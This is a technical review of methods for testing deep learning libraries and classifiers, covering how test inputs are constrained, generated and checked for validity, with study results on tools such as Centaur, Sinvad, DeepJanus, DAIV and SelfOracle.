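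That agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, read the code of 100 Python packages and wrote the Hypothesis constraints itself. Its instructions distinguish between sound constraints, which allow only inputs that the code expects, and complete ones, which allow every input it expects. When the two goals conflict, the agent should choose soundness and accept some missed bugs. Even so, two of the researchers reviewed 50 of its bug reports and judged only 56% to be valid. Of the 21 reports the model had rated highest, 18 were valid. Claude Opus 4.1 is an old model, so current ones can probably do better.

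Sometimes the code and its documentation differ on which inputs are valid, and only the developers can decide whether to change the code or the documentation. When aNNoTest triggered a failure in a JPEG-decoding function, Rezaalipour and Furia reported it to the maintainers of PyTorch's vision library, who corrected the documentation and left the code as it was.

Constraints extracted from documentation contain the documentation's mistakes as well as errors introduced by the extraction. Krodinger and colleagues gave Pynguin constraints that another group had extracted automatically from the PyTorch and TensorFlow manuals, with an accuracy of about 85%. The resulting tests covered an average of 38.6% of branches, compared with 33.4% without the constraints. Krodinger and colleagues warn that wrong or missing constraints can make Pynguin reject valid arguments or accept invalid ones.

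### What a crash cannot show

DenseNet's repaired line shows how much a crash oracle misses even in ordinary code. The fix rounds the result of the division down, so depths of 40, 41 and 42 all give 12 layers per block, and a caller who asks for 42 layers gets the same network as one who asks for 40. None of these depths causes a crash, so aNNoTest would pass all three. To catch the error, a tester would have to state what the output should be, for instance that the finished network has the requested depth. The agent found the NumPy bug with a check of this kind, that the numbers were positive.

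The DenseNet tests build a network but never train it or give it an image, so they produce no prediction that could change and cannot reveal brittleness. Rezaalipour and Furia acknowledge that finding poor robustness requires tests of a trained model.

Someone investigating a brittle classifier can still run such tests on the code that loads, scales and labels the pictures. A crash would reveal a mistake to fix, but passing tests would not rule out a mistake that doesn't cause a crash, such as scaling the pixels by the wrong factor.

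### Learning constraints from a library's own checks

PyTorch and TensorFlow each have hundreds of functions, too many to annotate quickly by hand. But the functions check most of their arguments and raise an exception when a check fails. Researchers who test these libraries therefore usually take an exception to mean that the input was invalid. They look for more serious symptoms, such as a crash that ends the whole program or different results on two kinds of processor.

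Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, used these exceptions to train classifiers that predict whether an input is valid. For each of 183 functions, they did the following:

1. Generate 10,000 inputs and run the function on each.
2. Label an input valid if the function returns normally and invalid if it raises an exception.
3. Replace every array by its shape, since the constraints mostly concern shapes, and keep the other arguments as numbers.
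4. Train several standard kinds of classifier on 80% of the examples and test them on the rest.

On average, the best classifiers recognised about eight in ten of the valid inputs, and about nine in ten of the inputs they accepted were valid.

The researchers then used the classifiers as a filter for ACETest, an existing generator that extracts constraints from a library's source code. ACETest produced 5,000 inputs for each of 41 functions, and the filter selected which ones to run. The pass rate, the share of executed inputs that the function accepted, rose from 29.1% to 60.7%.

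Much of this improvement comes from running fewer inputs rather than finding more valid ones. For one TensorFlow function, ACETest alone ran all 5,000 inputs in 32 seconds, and 235 were valid. With the filter, it ran 332 inputs in 10 seconds, and 143 were valid. The filter saved time on this function, but across all 41 functions the number of valid inputs per second fell from 58.3 to 42. It rose only for the 31 functions where ACETest alone had a pass rate below 40%, from 13.4 to 17.9.

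The filter can also discard inputs that trigger bugs. Molina and colleagues collected 40 bugs that ACETest had found earlier, but they could train classifiers for the functions involved in only 22 of them. The classifiers accepted the bug-triggering input in 16 of those cases and rejected it in the other six. They describe the effect on finding bugs as negligible, which is fair only for classifiers trained on enough valid examples. When at least 10% of the training inputs were valid, the success rate was 91%.

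The method has the same problem as Deal when a function has strict constraints. One PyTorch function multiplies two stacks of matrices. Both arguments must have exactly three dimensions, the stacks must contain the same number of matrices, and the matrices must have sizes that allow multiplication. On average, only four in 10,000 generated inputs met these conditions, and the classifier learned almost nothing from them.

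The labels also depend on the library's checks being correct. If a check wrongly rejects a valid input, the classifier learns to reject it too, and the faulty check goes undetected. Molina and colleagues compared the checks of ten functions, a small sample, with the documentation and found no inconsistency.

Naziri and colleagues avoid most of the waste by learning rules and generating inputs from them. Their tool, Centaur, first uses a language model to propose rules in a formal notation, such as the rule for adding two arrays. It tests each rule on known valid inputs and keeps it only if every input satisfies it. It then removes one rule at a time, generates new inputs, and drops the rule if the share of valid inputs does not fall. Finally, a solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of formulas, produces the test inputs.

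More than 98% of Centaur's inputs were valid in both libraries. On 30 functions for which Naziri and colleagues wrote the correct constraints by hand, 94% of the learned rules were right, and the learned rules covered 94% of the handwritten ones. The tests led to 26 bug reports, of which developers confirmed 18 and rejected four. One rejected report concerned a large difference between the results on two processors, which the developers attributed to normal differences in rounding. So even with accurate constraints, a test can fail spuriously because the oracle is too strict.

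### Rules that describe failing inputs

All these methods try to define valid inputs before testing. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) instead run the tests first, learn rules that describe which inputs fail, and then ask someone who knows the system whether those inputs were reasonable.

The researchers studied an aircraft autopilot and a system that divides internet capacity between applications, neither of which is a neural network. One test takes about half a minute on the autopilot and about four and a half minutes on the network system, so they could not run millions of tests. They ran a limited number, scored how well each one met the requirement, and trained models to predict the scores of further tests. When a prediction was too uncertain to tell whether a test would pass, they ran the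 real system. A standard algorithm learned if-then rules from all the results, and the researchers kept the rules for which every matching test had failed.

One autopilot requirement was to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. The algorithm learned this rule:

$$\text{if pitch} \le -28 \text{ and throttle} \le 0.1 \text{ for the first 300 seconds, then fail.}$$

The aircraft does not climb if the pilot points its nose down and gives the engine almost no power. According to its handbook, the pilot must raise the throttle and must not point the nose down in order to climb. The failures are therefore spurious, and changing the autopilot's code would not be appropriate.

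Jodat and colleagues used the handbook to confirm that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules were spurious in this way. They could not tell whether the other nine describe real faults or further unreasonable inputs. For the network system, an engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules. One rule was that quality suffers when three particular classes of traffic together use more than 75% of their combined maximum. The engineer could not have predicted that limit, but accepted the rule after an inspection of the source code showed that those three classes have priority over the rest.

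The method needs the expert because a rule that always predicts failure may describe either a bug or a misuse. For the original DenseNet function, the method might learn that every call fails if the first number in `input_shape` is below 20, and that every call fails if `dense_layers` is −1. Both rules would look equally certain, and only someone who knows that −1 is the default value could tell that the second one describes a fault.

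Jodat and colleagues do not recommend ignoring spurious failures. A pilot may set the controls wrongly, and a broken sensor may report impossible values, so a system needs safeguards against invalid inputs too. The autopilot rule could serve as one, for example by triggering a warning. Krodinger and colleagues likewise make their tool ignore the constraints for a quarter of its arguments to test whether the library's checks work.

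A function should do its job when its arguments are valid and reject invalid ones with a clear error, so a test that uses invalid arguments should expect that error. One of Centaur's bug reports concerns a PyTorch function that rearranges the channels of an image in groups. When called with three groups on an image with two channels, the function crashed the whole program instead of raising an exception. The request makes little sense, but a caller can recover from an exception and cannot recover from that crash. DenseNet has a milder form of the same weakness because it relies on Keras to reject an image that is too small. A one-line check next to the existing one for `compression` could require the image to be at least 20 pixels high.

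## Generating test images that stay valid

A tool that generates function arguments can draw them at random and discard the invalid ones, or draw only from permitted ranges. The same two methods exist for images, but nobody can specify the ranges of pixel values that make an image a picture of a panda.

Discarding invalid images works badly because almost every combination of pixels is meaningless. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels with 256 shades each, so there are $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$, possible pictures. Even if $10^{1000}$ of them were legible digits, the chance that a random picture is legible would be only one in $10^{888}$. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, add that nobody can define exactly which pictures are meaningful, so a programmer can't simply write a rule that keeps a search among them. They call this the semantic manifold problem.

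Most adversarial searches keep test images valid by changing a real photograph only very slightly. A tool that makes larger changes needs another way to keep the image meaningful.

### Pixel limits and uncertain labels

Discarding invalid pictures can be wasteful even when the tests stay close to a real picture. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, by Downing and Bultan, presents MuL2, a tool that tests a classifier around many labelled pictures at once. It moves a labelled picture a fixed Euclidean distance $r$ in a random direction. Much of an MNIST picture is black, so a random direction almost always makes some pixels darker than black, which no image file can represent.

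MuL2 first reverses the change for any pixel that starts at a limit, but other pixels can still go past one. Rejecting every picture with such a pixel discarded 98.5% of the tool's MNIST samples. Setting the pixel to the limit instead discarded none, and raised the number of misclassified pictures found in two hours for one digit classifier from 4,897 to 10,798. However, the samples then no longer cover the surroundings of each picture evenly.

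These limits guarantee only that a picture can exist, and random static also satisfies them. MuL2 has a separate rule for uncertain labels. It does not report a failure if the misclassified picture is within $r$ of two labelled pictures from different classes, such as a 4 and a 9, because either label might be right. With larger distances, this rule removed 279 of 15,573 failures (1.8%) for the same digit classifier and 184 of 5,158 (3.6%) for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

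Those percentages don't estimate how many failures were spurious, because the rule depends on which labelled pictures the tester supplies. If those pictures don't include a 9 near an altered 4, MuL2 reports a failure even when the altered 4 has come to look like a 9. Downing and Bultan accept that digits become hard to identify as $r$ grows. The legible examples they show have an $r$ of 9.5, but the digit classifier's 15,573 failures come from an $r$ of 11.

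### Searching a compressed space

Sinvad, the tool that Kang and colleagues propose, searches only among pictures that resemble real ones. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called its code (400 numbers for MNIST), and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. The decoder has learned to produce pictures like those in its training data, so a search that changes only the code is unlikely to produce static.

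To find a picture that resembles a 4 but gets a different answer from the classifier, Sinvad does the following:

1. Encode a real picture of a 4.
2. Produce many variations of its code and decode each one.
3. Run the classifier on the decoded pictures and rule out those that it still calls "4".
4. Keep the codes closest to the original code, vary them again, and repeat.

The search can change any of the 400 numbers, but the decoder stays fixed. To show the effect, Kang and colleagues ran one search on raw pixels and another on codes. Both started from random values and aimed for an image that was equally unusual for the classifier. Both reached the target, but the pixel search produced something like static, while the code search produced something like a digit.

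A picture can look like a digit without having a clear label. In a later study with more than 500 people and 800 pictures, the same researchers compared several generators on pictures designed to confuse a classifier. People found Sinvad's pictures the most confusing and tended to see both classes in them. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that Sinvad's codes match human perception. But a test that expects "4" for such a picture may fail even if the classifier's answer is reasonable.

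Sinvad can also help find faulty training data. Some digits, such as 4 and 9, are easier to turn into one another because they look alike. Kang and colleagues measured how often the search succeeded for each pair of digits. When they deliberately mixed up some training labels, the success rates revealed the problem sooner than the ordinary test images did.

### Changing features inside a generator

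The method that exposed the bias about cloudy skies and castles works inside a different kind of generative network. Dunn and colleagues use BigGAN, which takes a list of random numbers and the name of a class and produces a picture through a series of layers. Early layers mostly determine what objects appear and where, and later ones handle materials, edges and colours. If $g_i$ is the calculation in layer $i$ and $o_i$ its output, the method adds an adjustment $p_i$ to each output:

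$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i.$$

All the adjustments start at zero, which gives an ordinary picture of, say, a castle. The search then follows the gradient through both networks and gradually increases the adjustments until the classifier's prediction changes. The combined size of the adjustments must stay below a limit. Dunn and colleagues adjust only the first six of the 18 layers because those layers control features that people can recognise.

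The generator's weights and the requested class stay fixed, while the shape, position, texture and colour of objects may vary. The requested class is only one influence on the picture, and large adjustments can override it. That may be why about a fifth of the tests lost their original label. A tighter limit on these adjustments would preserve more labels, but the search would take longer to find each failure.

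Dunn and colleagues consider 80% validity good enough for revealing faults. That is reasonable if a developer looks at the failing images, but retraining on all of them would train the classifier on wrong labels for about one in five.

### Moving the points of a drawing

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, do without a trained generator. Their tool, DeepJanus, converts a digit into a drawing made of Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on the positions of a few points. It then searches for pairs of similar digits on either side of the line between right and wrong answers:

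1. Take a digit that the classifier gets right and make two copies of its drawing.
2. Move a randomly chosen point in one copy.
3. Turn the drawing back into pixels. If the result breaks a constraint or matches the earlier version or the other copy, try again.
4. Run the classifier on both digits. For each, subtract the highest confidence in any wrong digit from the confidence in the right one.
5. Multiply the two results. If they are 0.3 and −0.2, for example, the product is −0.06, and a negative product means that the classifier gets exactly one of the pair wrong.
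6. Repeat, favouring pairs with low products, pairs whose members are alike, and pairs that differ from those already found.

The set of curves stays the same and only their points move, so the strokes remain smooth. But DeepJanus measures the distance between the two digits in a pair, not their distance from the original, so both can drift away from it over thousands of rounds until neither is still a 5.

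Riccio and Tonella applied the tool to an accurate digit classifier (99.11%) and a poor one (84.34%). The two differed only in their learning rate, which was 1 for the accurate classifier and 0.001 for the poor one. People looked at 90 failing digits for each classifier, with one person per digit. They recognised 69 of the accurate classifier's 90 as the original digit, so about 23% of its failures were doubtful. The share of valid failures was higher for the poor classifier. In the examples they show, the poor classifier's misclassified 5s are still obviously 5s, while the accurate classifier's look partly like a 9 or like no digit.

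They consider this the right outcome, since a good classifier should fail only on images that people would also struggle to classify. A high share of spurious failures can therefore be a good sign, as it was for the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

DeepJanus also tested networks that steer a car in a simulator. It alters a road by moving the points that define it, and rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed square. Validity can be checked against American highway guidelines, which recommend that bends have a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. The well-trained network left its lane almost exclusively on roads that broke the guidelines. A network trained on data from a single wavy road also failed on many valid ones.

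### Realistic pictures with the wrong label

An invisible pixel change is unlikely to alter the correct label, but larger, more natural changes are more likely to. Someone can move the lines of a 4 little by little until it becomes a 9, and nearly every picture along the way looks like handwriting. The label changes somewhere in the middle, but the realism of the pictures doesn't show where. Limiting the distance between codes or between pixels doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

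Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to keep more labels by pulling each code towards the average code. If $w$ is the original code and $\bar{w}$ the average, the new code is

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w}).$$

Setting $\psi$ to 1 leaves the code unchanged, while setting it to 0.6 keeps 60% of the code's distance from the average, which usually gives a more typical picture. The researchers used StyleGAN2, a generative network whose layers control different aspects of a picture. They mixed the code for one class with the code for a rival class and searched for the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's answer.

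Two people then looked at each failing picture and its original class and judged whether the picture was a valid example of that class. The table gives the share of failures they accepted as valid and correctly labelled.

| $\psi$ | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 44% | 92% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 100% | 64% |

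Each figure comes from only 25 pictures, so the improvement on CIFAR-10 was from 13 valid pictures to 17. Showing people the expected class may also have made them more willing to accept it. The valid pictures became more alike, too. On MNIST, a measure of their variety fell from 0.194 to 0.152 when $\psi$ was lowered from 1 to 0.6.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) try to work out when the label should stay the same instead of assuming that it does. Their tool, Detect, changes one of a StyleGAN generator's 9,088 internal settings at a time. If a change greatly reduces the classifier's confidence, Detect uses a vision-language model to compare the old and new pictures and check whether the relevant feature has changed. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, a raised eyebrow is irrelevant, so the picture keeps its label, but if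 the glasses change, the vision-language model relabels the picture.

This can still go wrong, because one setting often affects several features. If removing the glasses also alters an eyebrow slightly, Detect treats the setting as relevant and ignores the eyebrow.

Chen and colleagues report how similar the altered pictures are to the originals, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. On the eyeglasses task, Detect averaged 0.73, and Mimicry, an earlier tool that blends codes from two classes, averaged 0.42. The study does not measure what share of the failures are valid and keep their label. A high similarity score is weak evidence that the label is unchanged, since removing a pair of glasses changes the label but only a small part of the picture.

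They also identified the settings that strongly influenced two eyeglasses classifiers, both more than 99% accurate. Of those settings, 65% were relevant to eyeglasses for one classifier and 41% for the other. The rest controlled such things as eyebrow height, clothing and lighting. These figures show how much each classifier relies on irrelevant features, but they are not failure rates, because a setting counted as influential once it lowered the classifier's score by 40%, even if the answer stayed correct.

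### Keeping a picture and its text consistent

Vision-language models create another problem, because the correct answer depends on the picture and the text together. Suppose a caption describes a dark red car as "red". The caption stays true if the car is made a lighter red or if "red" is changed to "dark red", but making both changes makes it false.

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) combines a restricted search with checks before and after each test. The tool encodes a picture as a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 8,192, replaces the 15 most frequent codes with others, and decodes the result. For the text, it paraphrases the sentence, swaps some words and keeps the versions closest to the original.

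VLTest then filters out unsuitable variations before testing the model. A new text must imply the original and follow from it, and a new picture must be similar enough to the original. For some tasks, VLTest also checks how well the picture and text match. The text filter raised the share of new texts that kept the expected answer from 78.8% to 93.1%, and the picture filter raised the share of new pictures that did so from 86.5% to 95.4%.

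If the model then gives an unexpected answer, another model judges whether the original correct answer still applies to the new input. The judge is given both inputs and the original correct answer, but not the tested model's output. In a separate step, it decides whether that output is wrong. Of 148,314 unexpected answers from six models, the judge confirmed 81.7% as failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed. Most of the rest involved an invalid input or a correct answer in different words. The judge makes mistakes, but people who checked samples of its confirmed failures agreed with roughly nine in ten.

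VLTest also tests each change separately before combining them. In one example, it altered the shading of some brown donuts and reworded the question "What color are the donuts?" The model answered "brown" after either change alone but "yellow" after both. That was a genuine failure, but in 8.3% of the unexpected answers to combined changes, the combination changed the correct answer even though each change alone preserved it.

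Any tool that encodes and decodes real pictures can lose details such as colours, counts and lettering, which can change the correct answer. Duan and colleagues found that this happened to 2% to 6% of the inputs before VLTest edited any codes. VLTest discards those inputs and starts from the decoded version of each remaining picture.

### How much realism a test needs

In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo argue that a neural network test is only as useful as it is realistic. Testing is meant to find situations in which the system will fail in use, and carefully calculated noise is unlikely to occur by accident. Developers may also not know how to fix a failure caused by such noise.

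This is a good argument for testing against accidents but a weaker one for security. An attacker can produce the noise deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich did against commercial models.

Realism is also a stricter requirement than validity as Riccio and Tonella defined it in 2022, which needs only a recognisable picture. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) suggest in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that a cartoon-like picture may be invalid even if people can identify the object. The better requirement depends on which pictures the system will receive. A classifier that sorts pictures from the internet will receive cartoons, but one for photographs from a car's camera never will.

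A generator learns what is realistic from its training pictures, which limits the tests it can make. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE was trained on only a small sample of all realistic pictures. If the training data contain very few 7s with a bar across the stem, the VAE will rarely generate one, and a classifier trained on the same data may well misclassify them. The tests will therefore tend to miss inputs that would fail. Pulling codes towards the average makes this worse. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by starting with generators trained on large, varied collections, since a generator trained only on the classifier's own data usually offers fewer features to change.

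Developers can control some image generators by training an additional network on pictures paired with the features they want, but the network then learns to produce only what those pairs cover. HyNeA, a tool by Weissl and colleagues, needs no such pairs. It starts with a picture from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. It then adjusts an additional network, separately for each test, until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while trying to keep the new picture's pixels close to those of the first.

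HyNeA can therefore find failures without having seen similar ones, and people rated its pictures as up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier tools. But its diffusion model learned from past pictures and does not change during the search, so anything the model has never seen is still hard to generate.

DeepJanus does not learn from existing pictures and can draw shapes that nobody has written before. But someone has to design the drawing model by hand, and Kang and colleagues doubt this would be practical for photographs as varied as those in ImageNet.

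## Checking whether generated inputs are valid

Every kind of generator sometimes produces a picture that shows nothing recognisable or no longer fits its expected label, and people cannot check every failing picture by hand. Researchers have therefore built validators, programs that judge whether a generated picture is valid. Most validators measure how closely a picture resembles the classifier's training data, which does not fully establish whether the picture is recognisable and fits its label.

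### Rebuilding a picture

The variational autoencoder (VAE) that Sinvad uses to generate pictures can also check them. The tester compares each picture with the version that the decoder rebuilds from its code. Training reduces the difference between the two while keeping the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The code is too short to store every pixel separately, so the VAE relies on regularities in its training pictures, such as pale strokes on a black background. A new handwritten digit shares these regularities, so the VAE rebuilds it almost intact, but it distorts a picture of a shoe.

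Suppose a VAE rebuilds a four-pixel picture with brightness (0, 0, 1, 1) as (0.1, 0, 0.9, 1). The error, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 0.02. Turning the black pixels grey changes the picture to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). If the VAE still returns (0.1, 0, 0.9, 1) because it was trained only on black backgrounds, the error rises to 0.42, although the white shape is the same. A validator needs a threshold to decide which errors are too large.

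### Two ways to set the threshold

Dola and colleagues set the threshold with pictures that clearly do not belong. Their validator, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), uses a VAE whose decoder gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each pixel instead of a single value. The score of a picture $x$ is its probability under that prediction. With normal distributions, the logarithm of the score is

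$$\log p(x) = -\sum_i \left[ \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right] + \text{constant}.$$

A pixel far from its predicted value lowers the score, and lowers it more if the predicted spread was small.

The tester then chooses a foreign collection with the same picture size but unrelated contents. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing for MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

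$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of rejected pictures that are foreign and $R$ is the share of foreign pictures that the validator rejects. Suppose a lenient threshold rejects 80 of 100 clothing pictures and none of 100 digits. Then $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.89. A stricter one that rejects 95 clothing pictures and five digits has an $F$ of 0.95, so DAIV would prefer it. On real test pictures, DAIV wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing. For house numbers, the two error rates were 2.4% and 6.19%.

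SelfOracle, originally a tool for detecting unusual situations in self-driving cars, needs no foreign pictures. Riccio and Tonella describe how it fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, to the VAE's errors on the training pictures. The tester chooses an acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$, and the threshold $\theta$ follows from

$$\int_\theta^\infty f(e)\, de = \alpha,$$

where $f$ is the fitted curve and $e$ the error. With the rate of 0.01% that Riccio and Tonella chose, about six of MNIST's 60,000 training digits should lie beyond the threshold. This avoids a difficult choice of foreign pictures. But SelfOracle learns nothing about invalid pictures, so a low false alarm rate does not indicate how many of them it will accept.

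### How invalid tests inflate coverage

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which adapts a method for exploring the paths through ordinary programs. They tested four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers. DAIV rejected 42% of the generated pictures on average, but the rate varied widely. It rejected more than 90% of the pictures for every digit classifier when DeepXplore covered part of a digit with a patch, but less than 1% when DeepXplore changed small squares. It rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits for three classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. It rejected everything that DeepConcolic produced.

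Invalid pictures are a problem even if nobody looks at the failures, because these tools are all designed to raise neuron coverage. A neural network has no separate part for handling invalid inputs, so they can make its main logic look better tested than it is. In a digit classifier with 52 neurons, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests activated 36 neurons and its first 100 invalid ones activated 35. Together they activated 42, so the invalid tests raised coverage from 69% to 81%. DLFuzz's invalid tests for the same classifier did not raise coverage above what its valid tests reached.

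Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests for every combination of classifier, tool and coverage criterion, using four criteria. The invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage in 72% of the comparisons. A third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, and without it the share falls to about 59%. Even at that share, coverage is a poor guide for a search, because raising it doesn't steer the search away from invalid pictures.

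All these figures depend on which inputs DAIV accepts as valid, and Dola and colleagues found that another validator could give different results. They replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates the probability of a picture directly. It distinguished digits from clothing just as well, with an F-measure of 0.99. Yet it rejected every digit from DLFuzz, and more than 60% of DLFuzz's house numbers, where the VAE had rejected only 9% to 20%. Distinguishing digits from clothing is evidently too easy a test for a validator that must assess slightly noisy digits.

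They also used the VAE during the search, by adding its score to the quantity that DeepXplore tries to increase:

$$\text{DeepXplore's objective} + \lambda \, p(x).$$

The number of valid tests rose 5.6-fold for digits and 1.6-fold for house numbers, and the average time to produce one fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. However, the same VAE guided the search and classified the results as valid or invalid. The experiment shows that a search can produce images that pass the VAE's check, but people might judge them differently.

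### Comparing validators with people

In a 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella asked people whether generated inputs were valid. They ran five test input generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, Dunn and colleagues' method of changing features inside a generator. Each tool made 100 failing images from the digit 5 for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN. All except DeepJanus, which could not generate complex photographs, also made 20 from the class "pizza" for ImageNet.

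Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online and showed each picture to two of them. For the digits and house numbers, people chose one of the ten digits or answered that the picture was not a digit of that kind. For ImageNet, they chose between the expected class, the classifier's answer, another real object and no real object. Riccio and Tonella excluded pictures when the two people disagreed about their validity, which left 478 of 500 handwritten digits, 366 of 500 house numbers and 70 of 80 ImageNet pictures.

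The validators accepted 84% of the generated pictures on average and agreed with people about 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but their detailed counts are less encouraging.

| Validator and collection | Valid pictures it accepted | Invalid pictures it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV, MNIST | 321 of 459 | 0 of 19 |
| SelfOracle, MNIST | 399 of 459 | 0 of 19 |
| DAIV, SVHN | 218 of 296 | 40 of 70 |
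| SelfOracle, SVHN | 249 of 296 | 29 of 70 |
| DAIV, ImageNet | 64 of 64 | 0 of 6 |
| SelfOracle, ImageNet | 64 of 64 | 0 of 6 |

People considered 819 of the 914 pictures valid. A program that accepted everything would therefore have agreed with them 90% of the time, whereas DAIV agreed 70% of the time and SelfOracle 81%. Most of the invalid house numbers that the validators rejected came from DeepJanus, whose black-and-white outlines look nothing like the photographs in SVHN. Both validators rejected nearly all of these outlines, including 46 that people could read. Of the 65 invalid pictures that DeepJanus did not make, SelfOracle rejected none and DAIV rejected ten.

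SelfOracle is still in use. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses it to check generated failures and cites its high agreement with human assessors.

### Grey backgrounds and changed house numbers

DAIV did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. People agreed with one another on 93 of the 100 pictures, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. DAIV accepted all 18 invalid pictures and rejected 65 of the valid ones, so it matched people's judgment on only 10 of the 93, or 11%.

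Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to the background. Every MNIST picture has a black background, but DeepXplore can change any pixel, so its digits often have some grey around them. The VAE reconstructs these grey areas badly, although they hardly matter to people. DeepXplore's lighting change also turned some digits almost completely black or white, so nobody could read them. An almost uniform picture may be easy to reconstruct, which would explain why DAIV accepted invalid pictures.

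Sinvad's 100 house-number pictures had the opposite problem. Both validators accepted all of them. People agreed on the validity of 74 and considered 67 of those (90%) valid, but only about six of the 67 valid pictures (9%) still showed a 5, the expected answer. So about 8% of the 74 pictures were true misclassifications, or 6% of all 100 if none of the 26 disputed pictures counts. In nearly all the other valid pictures, the expected answer was wrong, as in one that had become a clear 1.

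The table gives the share of pictures that people considered valid, followed by the share of those valid pictures that kept their label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

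The ImageNet percentages are based on very few images. People agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 images, so its 60% means six images. The study also used only one starting class per dataset, and a 5 may be easier or harder to change into another digit than an 8.

DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is surprising for a tool that makes small changes. Riccio and Tonella point out that tools of this kind either have no distance limit or apply it only to each step, so the changes can add up. The house-number photographs are also blurry and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. The surveys did not measure how often people misread the unaltered photographs, so the changes may not have caused every lost label.

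### Unfamiliar, invalid and mislabelled

A VAE detects only whether a picture is unlike its training data, so a validity check based on one can reject good tests and accept bad ones.

| Picture | What people see | Typical validator result | Useful as a test that expects "5" or "pizza"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 5 on a grey background | A 5 | Rejected as unfamiliar | Yes |
| Jumble of unrelated fragments made from "pizza" | No real object | Accepted | No, it is invalid |
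| Realistic house number 1 made from a 5 | A 1 | Accepted | No, it is mislabelled |

No threshold would solve the third problem, because the VAE receives only the picture and not the expected label. A realistic 1 gets the same score whether the expected label is "1" or "5". Riccio and Tonella therefore recommend that test generators check whether the label is preserved as well as whether the input is valid.

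The jumbled ImageNet pictures passed as valid for a different reason. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs of varied subjects, and a VAE trained on them learns a large stock of edges, colours and textures. It can rebuild almost any picture from these, including one whose parts make no sense together. DAIV's foreign collection for ImageNet was photographs of celebrities. Faces contain many of the same edges and textures, so the scores of the two collections overlapped and no threshold separated them well.

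Dola and colleagues knew of a similar problem, in which a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers higher scores than images like those it was trained on. They tested only on MNIST and SVHN because earlier research had not found this effect there, so DAIV's good results on those two datasets were a poor guide to how it would do on more complex ones.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) later compared generators in a study involving 364 human assessors, treating validity and label preservation separately. On complex datasets, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label than simpler generators, while VAEs were good enough for handwritten digits.

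### Asking people about the difficult cases

A validator can also compare the altered picture with its original, which gives it some information about what should have stayed the same. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combine 13 measures, nearly all of them comparisons of this kind. Their tool, HiL-TV, works as follows:

1. People label a small share of the picture pairs as valid or invalid.
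2. A standard classifier learns which combinations of the 13 measures go with a valid change.
3. The classifier judges the remaining pairs, and HiL-TV accepts the judgements whose confidence is above a chosen level.
4. People label a few of the uncertain pairs, the classifier trains again with their answers, and the process repeats until no pair is left.

The researchers tested it for a company whose software looks for defects in power equipment. The company wanted to know whether software trained on South Korean photographs would work in Canadian weather. An image generator added three strengths of rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs. Two people rejected distorted or illogical pictures, and company experts then rejected any in which a defect had appeared or disappeared. A valid picture therefore had to keep its original label. If the photograph showed a cracked insulator, for example,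 the generated picture had to show the crack too. Of the 6,493 pictures on which the two people agreed, only 54.2% were valid.

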